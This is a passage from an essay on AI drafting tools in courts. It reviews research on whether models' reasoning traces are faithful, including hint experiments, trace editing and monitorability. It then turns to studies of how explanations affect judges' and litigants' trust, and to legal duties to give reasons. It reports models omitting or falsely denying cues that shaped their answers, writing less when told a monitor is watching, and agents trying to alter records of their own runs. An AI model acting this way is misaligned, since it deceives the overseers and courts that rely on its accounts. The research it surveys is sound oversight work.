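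Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but they were not finished in September 2026. The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A court that buys a system before the standards are finished has to put its requirements in the contract. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. For the drafting tool, buyers should also ask whether the log lists the decision that came sixth.

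## Does the written reasoning in the log match what produced the answer?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a drafting tool's audit trail may store this text, called a reasoning trace. In the trace for the trade-secret dispute, the model might compare P1 with P2, consider the disclosure to outsiders and conclude that the owner should win. A hash chain can help show that nobody has altered the trace, but it can't show that the model reached its recommendation in the way the trace describes.

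### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes a trace one token at a time, like any other text. When it writes that the owner should win, the three pages of the trace are already part of its input and may affect the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the file, including parts the trace never mentions.

Writing helps a model with hard problems because a transformer performs a limited number of steps for each token. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper can write down an intermediate result and continue from there, and a written trace lets a model do the same. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that thinking out loud therefore puts more of the relevant computation into words. It also argues that traces are less reliable when they come from ordinary models merely prompted to think step by step. Developers train those models to produce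 text that looks helpful, and the trace is part of that text. Reasoning models, by contrast, learn to write long traces largely through rewards for correct final answers.

A trace misleads if the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the trace. The name of the owner's law firm might already make a win for the owner very likely, and the three pages would then only supply arguments for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of this, which is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions but supports it with different reasoning. A judge could ask whether the owner should win and then, in a new conversation, whether the rival should. If the tool repeatedly answers yes to both, with a coherent argument each time, it is fitting some of its arguments to the answer. The paper found that reasoning models were generally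 more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

A trace may also omit the factor that decided the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. People do this too, like the judges in Posner and Saran's comparison who never mentioned sympathy.

Sometimes the log contains only a summary of the trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model and withheld the full trace, and other providers have since done the same. If the model wrote a page about whether competitors could reverse-engineer the product, the summary might leave that out. The hash chain would then protect the summary from undetected changes, but only the provider could compare it with the full trace. A court that wants the full trace has to require it in the contract.

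A log with the final draft and a summary may still omit something from the full trace, because a model's trace can include a cue that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight models.

### Planting a cue

Researchers test for omissions with the hint experiment, a counterfactual test that ends with a reading of the trace. A version for the drafting tool would have four steps:

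1. Run a set of case files and note the recommendation in each.
2. Add a cue that has no legal weight and points to a different result, such as a note that the president of the court expects the rival to win.
3. Run the files again and pick out those in which the recommendation has moved to the result in the note.
4. Read the traces for those files and count how many give the note as a reason.

Suppose the tool recommends the owner in all 100 files without the note, but recommends the rival in 40 of them when the note is added. If 10 of those 40 traces mention the note's influence, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. But some recommendations would have changed anyway, because the output is partly random. If a second run without the note changes 8 of the 100 recommendations, the note probably caused only about 32 of the 40 changes. If all 10 mentions are among those 32, the corrected rate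 is 10 out of 32, or about 31 per cent.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran the first well-known experiments of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they put several solved multiple-choice questions before the real one and ordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models tended to choose A for the real question too. Their written reasoning gave substantive grounds for A and did not mention the pattern. Across 13 tasks, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

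Those models date from before developers trained models specifically to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that had this training, using six types of cue, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models mentioned cues less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lawyer should not assume that a long trace discloses what influenced the answer.

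*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another experiment, which compared three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, with models that lack reasoning training and found the reasoning models substantially more faithful. The experiment used only one type of cue, in which the user states an opinion. The two results are compatible because a model can mention cues far more often than its predecessors and still omit most of them.

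Some traces contain a false denial. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that demonstrably used a hint in a question but wrote that they saw none. For a court, this is worse than an omission, because a judge who finds no mention of a hint might still wonder whether there was one, but may stop wondering after reading a denial.

All of this evidence comes from general test questions, mostly multiple-choice, and from models that are old by the end of 2026, so the percentages do not apply to a drafting tool with a court file. The auditor can still use the method, and her test with the law firm's name already includes most of it. She only has to read the traces for the files in which the recommendation changed.

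### Editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same however much of the reasoning is missing or wrong, the model probably did not need the written reasoning.

In the trade-secret dispute, an experimenter could stop the model after its discussion of P1, change "P1 binds this court" to "a higher court has overruled P1", and let the model continue. If it still recommends ruling for the owner with the same confidence, its discussion of P1 may not have affected the recommendation. The false sentence may also have had no effect because it contradicted the file, so the experimenter has to read what the model wrote next.

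Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. The benefit of writing out the reasoning did not seem to come merely from the extra computing time or from information encoded in the exact wording, which suggests that the content mattered where the answers did depend on it.

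A trace can pass this test and still mislead. Suppose the law firm's name leads the model to write that the owner's precautions, such as locks and passwords, were thorough, and that sentence then leads it to recommend in the owner's favour. If the experimenter changes the sentence, the recommendation changes, so the trace did affect the answer. But the model would have described the same precautions as thin for a different firm. The auditor would discover this only by changing the name and comparing how the two traces describe the precautions.

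Editing a trace also requires control over the text that the model continues from. A court that runs its own model has this control, but a provider that withholds its traces is unlikely to let customers rewrite them.

### Answers that need no visible working

A model that can work out more without writing needs to put less in its trace. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) on 2 December 2026. The report finds that many of the properties that let people catch a system doing something undesirable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

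One of these properties is that models need visible working to solve hard problems. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written steps, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed about 6 minutes at most. Both figures are estimates, and minutes of mathematics do not translate into minutes of legal work. Still, a law student could compare four factors across two precedents in a few minutes, so a model this strong may well be able to decide the trade-secret dispute before it writes anything about it.

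OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The standard measure of success at that stage is perplexity. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ] / n)

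Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written trace. Perplexity falls as a model gives the correct tokens higher probability. It is 4 if every correct token gets a probability of 0.25, and 2 if each gets 0.5. Because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, developers can hardly avoid improving this unwritten reasoning as they build more capable models in the usual way.

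Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a written trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its vectors through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation between written tokens. draganover calls on the leading laboratories to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without a written trace.

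OpenAI describes its measures as imperfect proxies. They test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whereas a drafting tool can usually write at length and may do so. A lawyer who could do a sum in her head may still do it on paper, and the paper would then be an accurate record. The results weaken the assumption that a trace must contain the decisive steps because the model could not have reached its answer without writing them down, but they do not show how often a trace omits those steps.

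Traces can also depend on who seems to be reading. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that evaluators were reading it. An auditor should therefore use test files that look like ordinary ones and compare the traces with those from daily use. Recent models are also better at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, though they do so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. That is another reason to log the vendor's standing instructions in full. For example, an instruction never to comment on a party's lawyers, perhaps added out of politeness, could leave the trace without the remarks about them that the auditor is looking for.

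### Reasons written for a known verdict

Training can teach a model to rationalise. Court records contain facts and outcomes, but few examples of reasoning in the form developers want from a model. Developers therefore often have a larger model, the teacher, write reasoning for a smaller one, the student, to imitate. Kang and colleagues did this for their Chinese criminal cases. They gave the teacher the court's judgment in each case and had it explain the judgment in four steps.

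The difficulty is visible in the training objective. Let F be the facts, Y the judgment and Z the reasoning. The teacher writes Z with both F and Y in front of it. The student sees only F, and training raises

log P(Z, Y | F) = log P(Z | F) + log P(Y | F, Z)

The first term rewards the student for producing, from the facts alone, text that the teacher could write only because it knew the result. Suppose two men broke a neighbour's arm in the same way, and one court imposed 8 months and another 14. The teacher might call the injury slight in the first case and considerable in the second. The student would learn from these examples that either word suits those facts and, through the second term, that the length of the sentence follows from the word. Given a third such case, it would choose between the words more or less at random and derive the length of the sentence from that choice. Its trace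 would affect the answer, and so pass Lanham and colleagues' test, but the file would provide no basis for the choice of word.

Telling the teacher to reason forwards from the facts improved the results of the 500-case test and also raised the student's score for predicted sentences from 0.522 to 0.551, where 1 is an exact match. But the teacher still has the answer when it reasons forwards, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations may be after-the-fact justifications. The worked examples that Yang and colleagues used for comparing charges carry the same risk.

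In the second stage of training, the student earned rewards for three things:

- correct articles, charges and sentences, in the required format (75 per cent of the total);
- a trace with all four parts, each of sufficient length (about 6 per cent);
- consistency between facts, article, charge and sentence (about 19 per cent).

The consistency reward's formulas use only the facts of the case and the student's predictions, which they compare with patterns in past cases. For example, they measure how common the predicted sentence is for the predicted charge. No part of the reward compares the statements in the trace with the file, so the trace can contain an invented fact without lowering the reward, provided the predictions are good.

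A sample in the paper may show the result. A man pushed his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes, breaking the neighbour's leg, and the court sentenced him to 12 months. The trace reaches 10 months after a reduction because he gave himself up and confessed, but the facts printed above it mention neither. The student's prediction still earns exp(−3 × 2/12), or 0.61 out of 1, for the sentence and full marks for the article and the charge. In a second sample, the trace includes a settlement of 22,000 yuan, while the printed facts mention the settlement but not the sum. The precise figure suggests that the researchers may have shortened the facts for printing, in which case the full version could also include the surrender, which a judge with the file could quickly check.

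Three legal experts rated the model's reasoning more highly after training. They assessed traces for 800 cases without knowing which version of the model had written them. The share of traces in which they found the section on the facts satisfactory rose from 62 per cent before this training to 88 per cent after both stages. For the section on the sentence, it rose from 28 to 70 per cent. These ratings measure the legal quality of the text, but the experts could not tell whether the text had produced the prediction.

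A developer could instead withhold the judgment from the teacher and keep only the traces that reach the right result. This would prevent the teacher from arguing towards a known answer, but some traces would still reach it through bad arguments or luck, and the student would learn from those too.

### Checking an argument against the cases

Whatever caused an answer, a reader can check the statements in a legal argument against the cases it cites. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (2025), Zhang, Gray and colleagues automated this check for arguments in CATO's three moves. They gave eight language models a new case and two precedents as lists of factors and asked for the argument. Another language model then extracted the factors from the finished text, and a program compared them with the original lists. (The paper calls an argument faithful if it invents no factors, which is different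 from being faithful to the model's own computation.)

The models avoided inventing factors with over 90 per cent accuracy, both on ordinary cases and on cases in which the two precedents had swapped roles. But they often failed to use all the relevant factors. In the trade-secret dispute, an argument for the rival that left out his best point, the disclosure to outsiders, would still contain nothing invented. A checker that looks only for false statements would pass it.

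In the third test, the new case shared no factors with the precedents, so there was no basis for an argument. The researchers had instructed the models to stop in this situation, but most wrote an argument anyway. For a judge, this is the most troubling of the three results, because she could not tell from a fluent comparison whether the precedent was comparable. The automatic check catches such arguments easily when somebody has already listed the factors, but with a real file, a program would have to extract them first and could make mistakes.

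Checking the written reasoning also cannot establish that the conclusion is right. An argument may contain only true statements but weigh them badly, and in Engel and colleagues' experiment the quality of the written reasoning only weakly predicted whether the outcome was correct.

### Is a partial account good enough?

The main reply to all this evidence is that it applies the wrong standard, because a trace that omits a hint is incomplete but may still be accurate in what it does contain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the note from the president of the court might lead the model to examine the rival's arguments first and more thoroughly, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The trace would record the arguments correctly and omit only why the model started with them.

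Defenders of traces can add that hint experiments use the least favourable kind of task, because a model that is given the answer has little reasoning to write down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, gave models hints that were too complicated to use without working through them, and the traces almost always revealed the hint. Traces can also expose conduct that researchers did not plant. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. 凤凰网科技 notes that when GPT-6 Astra's agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, their reasoning remained transparent.

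A lawyer can often check each step of the trace herself. Suppose a claimant had six years to sue over a breach of 14 March 2020, and negotiations stopped the clock for ten days. The trace gives the deadline as 24 March 2026 and concludes that a claim filed on 20 March was in time. The lawyer can verify the date of the breach, the length of the period, the rule on negotiations and the addition. If all four are right, the conclusion is sound whatever went on inside the model. She can do the same when the task is to calculate damages under a fixed formula, find the range of sentences for an offence or choose between the laws of two states under a clear rule. She can also check a list of factors that two cases share by looking for each one in the file.

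A developer can test whether a particular tool needs its trace for such a task by running the same hundred deadlines with and without written reasoning. If the share of correct answers falls from 95 to 40 per cent without it, the written reasoning helps produce the answers. If the share stays at 95, the trace may still be a correct justification, but it is not a reliable record of how the tool reached its answers. The test needs repeating with each new model, because a newer model may no longer need a trace for the same task.

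The reply is much weaker where the law leaves room for judgment. A competent writer can use the same file to defend either answer on whether a witness is believable, whether a restriction is proportionate, how serious an injury is within its category or whether a difference between two cases matters. The model may need only a few words to get from the facts to the result, and all of them can be true. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found no unsound analysis in pairs of answers in which the same model favoured opposite parties. On questions of judgment, a judge can use the trace as she would use counsel's argument for one side. Somebody has to change the facts and run the file again to learn what produced the recommendation.

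The checks also don't reveal omissions. A lawyer who verifies all four steps of the deadline calculation won't notice that a fifth rule is missing from the trace unless she already knows the rule or looks for it. That rule might, for example, give a claimant more time if the defendant concealed the breach.

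## Do explanations help people catch a wrong recommendation?

A judge can check a precedent or a deadline herself, but after reading a fluent explanation she may think she doesn't need to. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations lead to more checking or less, and the results depend largely on what the experimenters measure. Readers may like an explanation, trust the system more because of it, or agree with more of its recommendations, and still fail to reject the wrong ones.

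### More agreement, fewer errors caught

In a hypothetical example, lawyers review 100 recommendations in trade-secret cases, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One group sees only the recommendations, while a second group also sees a well-written explanation for each.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the tool (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
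| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The explanation raises the lawyers' trust and agreement, so they catch only 4 wrong recommendations instead of 10. But they also reject 12 fewer correct recommendations, so more of their final decisions are correct.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how good the tool is. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones that the lawyers accept, and b the share of wrong ones that they accept. If each case has only two possible results, then

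share of correct decisions = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The explanation raised the share of correct recommendations that people accepted from 80% to 95%, and the share of wrong ones they accepted from 50% to 80%. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, the explanation changes the share of correct decisions by 0.15p − 0.30(1 − p), which is a gain only when p is above two thirds. If the tool were right in 60 cases out of 100, the explanation would lower the number of correct decisions from 68 to 65.

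A study that reports only trust, agreement or final accuracy can therefore miss a fall in error detection, so it needs to report a and b separately. An explanation helps readers tell good advice from bad if it widens the gap between a and b, and here the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice automation bias. Legal commentators worry less about the opposite error, rejecting sound advice, but it also leads to wrong decisions.

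### Losing parties who trust the ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, one group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The table shows average answers on seven-point scales.

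| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The effects are substantial, although even participants who received an explanation scored above the midpoint, on average, for intention to appeal. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel the process is fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. These percentages are less certain than the differences between the groups, because people who are pleased with an explanation may rate both respect and trust higher.

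A general explanation of how an AI system works is the same for every ruling, so it gives no indication of whether a particular ruling is right. Yet it lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. Participants apparently responded at least as much to getting an explanation from the court as to any information that would help them find a mistake.

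Fewer appeals are welcome if the rulings are sound, but an explanation may also discourage people from appealing wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 per cent appeal whether or not the ruling was right. An explanation that reassures everyone equally might reduce this to 45 per cent. There would be 135 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but 15 more wrong rulings would go unchallenged. The court's statistics would show only that appeals had fallen by 150.

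An unfaithful explanation could have the same effect. Suppose the classifier that favours the owner's law firm contributes to a ruling against the rival, and this time the firm's claim is weak. The court tells the rival that the system compared his case with earlier ones and gave most weight to the owner's security measures. He feels the court has treated him properly and doesn't appeal, although an appeal might have exposed the error.

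Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal respect for people's need to understand a decision that affects them, which is a good reason to give them even to people who would never appeal. But a false explanation can also make a person feel respected, so a rise in trust isn't evidence that the explanation is true. The participants were also only imagining a dispute, whereas real litigants have legal costs and often a lawyer who has read the judgment. Either may matter more than how they feel about the process.

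### How judges respond to risk scores

The research on judges mostly concerns criminal risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research, most of it from the United States, in *Man and Machine*. They distinguish how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with it than without it. An accurate tool may not affect decisions if judges ignore it.

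The first randomised trial in real courts tested whether judges decide better with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score built from nine factors. Judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but they released people who went on to offend, and imposed needlessly strict conditions on others, about as often as judges who did not receive them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial's sample of 1,891 large enough to rule out a transformative effect. In theory, judge and tool should complement each other, because the judge can take account of things missing from the tool's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, while the tool treats like cases alike and is unaffected by fatigue.

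The 70 per cent agreement rate is a poor measure of the recommendations' influence. If the judges would have made the same choice in 65 per cent of cases without seeing a recommendation, the recommendations changed very few decisions. Participants in a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues predicted reoffending, and changed only 7 per cent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found that advice made such predictions more accurate, though still clearly less accurate than the algorithm's own. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

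Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions so far, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the influence of the recommendations even declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should calm fears of automation bias.

It should do so for risk scores, but not necessarily for drafting tools. Risk scores are not very accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so judges had good reason to disagree often. Disagreeing with a score also takes little effort, whereas a judge who rejects a finished draft has to write another. The review excludes document generation, and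 it reports the effects of recommendations, with or without an explanation.

### Overriding the right recommendations

Judges who often override a tool are acting independently of it, but their decisions may be worse than its advice. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, which may reflect the judges' own bias. Researchers who count good and bad overrides must also deal with missing outcomes. If a judge detains a man whom the tool rated safe, nobody can observe whether he would have offended if released.

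Angelova and colleagues partly overcame this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others. Among 62 judges, they found some whose decisions were better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely than others to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although having such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

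The researchers added this extra information, which they had collected from the case files, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. The model got better at predicting the good judges and worse at predicting the others, so the good judges seem to have picked out relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The sample was small, at 62 judges, but the result suggests that an explanation should list the facts a tool considered, so that a judge can work out which ones it missed. For an AI research assistant, the equivalent is a list of the documents it retrieved.

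More information won't help if the judge doesn't use it. American federal courts list up to thirteen factors when they assess whether consumers would confuse two trademarks, but a study in the review found that the courts appeared to use only two. A judge shown a display with twenty shaded passages and a bar for each doctrine might likewise rely on only one or two items. If those items are the most plausible ones, the rest of the display does little to help the judge catch a wrong recommendation.

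In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues studied how judges respond to counterfactual explanations that accompany the PSA. The title's question is a fair objection, because a judge must decide about the person in court, not someone slightly different. A counterfactual is more useful as a check on the tool. If the tool recommends detaining a defendant but would have recommended release had he been one year older, the judge learns that the case was close and that age tipped it. She can then ask whether age deserves that much weight. Unless she is told to use the explanation this way, she might reasonably ignore it as irrelevant. Yacoby and colleagues also note that, in recent experiments, explanations did not always improve people's use of algorithmic advice.

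### Explanations graded by lawyers

Researchers who build legal explanation systems often ask lawyers to grade the explanations. Nair and Anish (2026) did this for *Vichara*, a system that predicts whether an Indian appeal will succeed. Vichara breaks the case document into rulings on each issue, recording which court made each ruling and its reasons. It then writes an explanation under fixed headings: facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and predicted conclusion.

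Three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience graded 25 explanations from each of four language models, scoring clarity, linking and usefulness from 1 to 5. Clarity meant how readable and well structured the explanation was, linking meant how well it connected the facts and the law to the predicted outcome, and usefulness meant how much it would help a legal practitioner. Nair and Anish also used automatic metrics that compare an explanation with one written by an expert. The table includes one of these, METEOR, which measures overlap in wording. The accuracy and METEOR scores are based on a collection of 3,044 appeals.

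| Model | Correct predictions | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 23.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 20.6 |

Qwen did best on METEOR and most of the other automatic metrics, but the advocates gave it the lowest grade for linking, so measuring similarity of wording is evidently a poor substitute for asking a lawyer. The advocates' grades are also a poor guide to accuracy, since Mistral made the most wrong predictions and received the second-highest grades. All four models are small or older, but newer ones could show the same mismatch, because better writing makes any explanation easier to like.

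GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged 4.96 out of 5 for linking, although the model was wrong in almost one appeal in five. If the 25 graded explanations were typical, about five of them were for wrong predictions. The 25 explanations together lost only one point out of a possible 125. Even if all of that loss fell on the five explanations for wrong predictions, those five would still have averaged 4.8.

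The advocates may have been following the guidelines, which gave the top grade for linking to a justification that "clearly supports the predicted decision". A good argument for the wrong side meets that description. The advocates' grades agreed well with one another, so lawyers seem to share a sense of what a good explanation looks like. But Nair and Anish did not ask the advocates to identify wrong predictions, so the grades measure plausibility, as did the expert verdicts on extracted passages in human rights cases. A simulation test, which asks readers to predict a tool's next answer, comes closer to measuring understanding, but a reader who predicts the answer correctly may still not notice that it is wrong.

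The grades may also be higher than they would be for a pending case. Like the human rights classifiers, Vichara works from documents of decided cases, and it searches them for the sentences that give the court's ruling. Its explanation can therefore draw on the court's own reasoning.

Evaluations of AI tools in the justice system have a similar gap. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the UK evidence, found that these evaluations rely on users' reports of time saved and satisfaction with the output, and do not independently assess whether the tools helped to resolve legal problems more efficiently. A tool that made lawyers faster and more confident could do well in such an evaluation even if they caught fewer errors. The review also found no study of how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to triage, advise on or decide.

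### A trial that measures error detection

The grades leave open whether the advocates would have rejected more of the wrong predictions with the explanations than without them. To find out, researchers could give lawyers case files with recommendations, some of them wrong, and ask which ones they would follow. Chance would determine who sees which version:

- the file alone, with no recommendation;
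- the file and a recommendation;
- the file, a recommendation and the tool's real explanation;
- the file, a recommendation and a placebo explanation.

A language model would write the placebo from only the facts and the recommended result, with no information about how the tool reached that result. If lawyers caught as many errors with the placebo as with the real explanation, any benefit would come from having an argument to examine, not from learning how the tool works. If they caught fewer errors with either explanation than with the recommendation alone, that explanation would be harmful.

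To test whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations, researchers must know which recommendations are wrong. This is easier with risk scores, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically hard to measure. A trial could avoid much of this difficulty by using questions with clear answers, such as deadlines or disputes that a binding precedent settles. For closer cases, a panel of specialists could decide in advance which recommendations no competent lawyer should follow.

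The errors should be of several kinds, because an explanation may expose one kind and hide another. For example, a list of retrieved documents could reveal a missing precedent but not the influence of a law firm's name. A convincing heat map might make that influence even harder to find. The lawyers should also have to say what is wrong with each recommendation they reject, since someone who rejected half of the recommendations at random would catch about half of the errors.

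Such a trial needs far more than three lawyers. Suppose lawyers catch 50 per cent of the errors without an explanation, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. Each group must then assess about 170 wrong recommendations by the usual formula, which takes 34 lawyers if each assesses five. Because one lawyer's answers tend to be similar, the number could easily rise to about 50 per group, or 200 across the four groups.

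The share of wrong recommendations could distort the result. If a quarter are wrong, participants will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in the office, where errors may be rare. Using fewer wrong recommendations would be more realistic but would require more files or more lawyers. The time spent reading explanations could also distort the result. If explanations add five minutes per file and improve error detection, the researchers should check whether five more minutes with the file alone would have helped as much.

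The Dublin experiment could be adapted to test whether explanations help litigants catch a wrong ruling. Half of each group would receive a ruling with a serious error, such as a finding that contradicts an agreed fact, and the other half would receive a sound one. If an explanation helped people contest mistakes, it would lower their intention to appeal the sound ruling and raise their intention to appeal the faulty one. If it lowered both equally, it would have increased trust in the court without helping the losing party find errors.

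## What explanation does the law require from a court or an AI system?

Courts explain their decisions partly out of respect for the people affected. Written reasons also help the losing party and an appeal court find mistakes, and they guide later cases, because nobody can follow or distinguish a precedent without knowing what the court ruled and on which facts. An explanation can make the losing party feel respected without exposing a wrong ruling.

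### What each purpose calls for

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, connect a litigant's right to contest AI output with theories of fair procedure. Utilitarians value the right because it corrects errors. Dignity-based theories value it in itself, as a way of respecting the litigant as a rational and autonomous person, while relational theories emphasise that the litigant is also a social being. The choice of theory affects whether courts should explain how the system works in general or how it produced one output, whether a plausible approximation is good enough, and whether courts should prefer an interpretable system even if it is less accurate. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards the relational approach because it focuses on whether the right works in practice.

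Suppose the rival loses the trade-secret dispute after the judge consults the classifier that favours the owner's law firm. To find an error, he needs a faithful explanation of this output. A general description with an error rate would not tell him whether his case is one of the errors, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation would lead him to focus his appeal on the security measures instead of the classifier's bias.

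If the purpose of an explanation is to show respect, the litigant needs an answer to his arguments in words he can follow. Faithfulness matters here too, because giving a rational adult a false account of a decision is disrespectful even if it satisfies him. If the purpose is to guide later courts, the cause of the decision hardly matters. Those courts need the ruling, and an exact account of how one model processed one file would not give them a rule to apply.

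ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, predicts outcomes but cannot explain how it reached a particular prediction, so users get a general description. Brazil's INACIA sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law and writes specific reasons for each result. A litigant would find these reasons more useful than ADELE's general description, but because a language model writes them, they may be no more than plausible.

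In *Re B* (2026), an English family court judge had to explain her findings to two parents with learning difficulties. According to The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice, Judge Hesford published the full judgment with two AI-generated versions meant to be easier to follow, one in simplified language and one in bullet points and emoji. Providing these versions shows respect for the parents. It is also important to check them against the full judgment, because the parents would find it hard to notice any differences.

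### The judge's duty to give reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment. It also gives them a right to adversarial proceedings, under which the court must disclose the relevant documents it holds. As of late 2025, Metikoš and van Domselaar had found no case law on what either right means for AI that assists judges.

The right to a reasoned judgment concerns justification, so the rival could complain that the judgment ignored his main argument, but probably not that it left out a model's calculations. The right to adversarial proceedings might go further. If the judge read a tool's memo comparing P1 with P2, the rival could argue that he should have had a chance to answer it. The court could reply that the memo was part of its private preparation, like a law clerk's note.

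### Why handing over the algorithm is not enough

European data protection law focuses more on how a machine reached its result. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit.

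The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought this should include the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

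The judges in Luxembourg instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation is meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, so she has to be able to understand it. The firm could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and had to make clear which of her data it had used.

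For this kind of profiling, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. An invented example is "We would have rated you creditworthy if you had lived at your address for three years instead of one." CK could dispute the one-year figure at once by producing an old lease.

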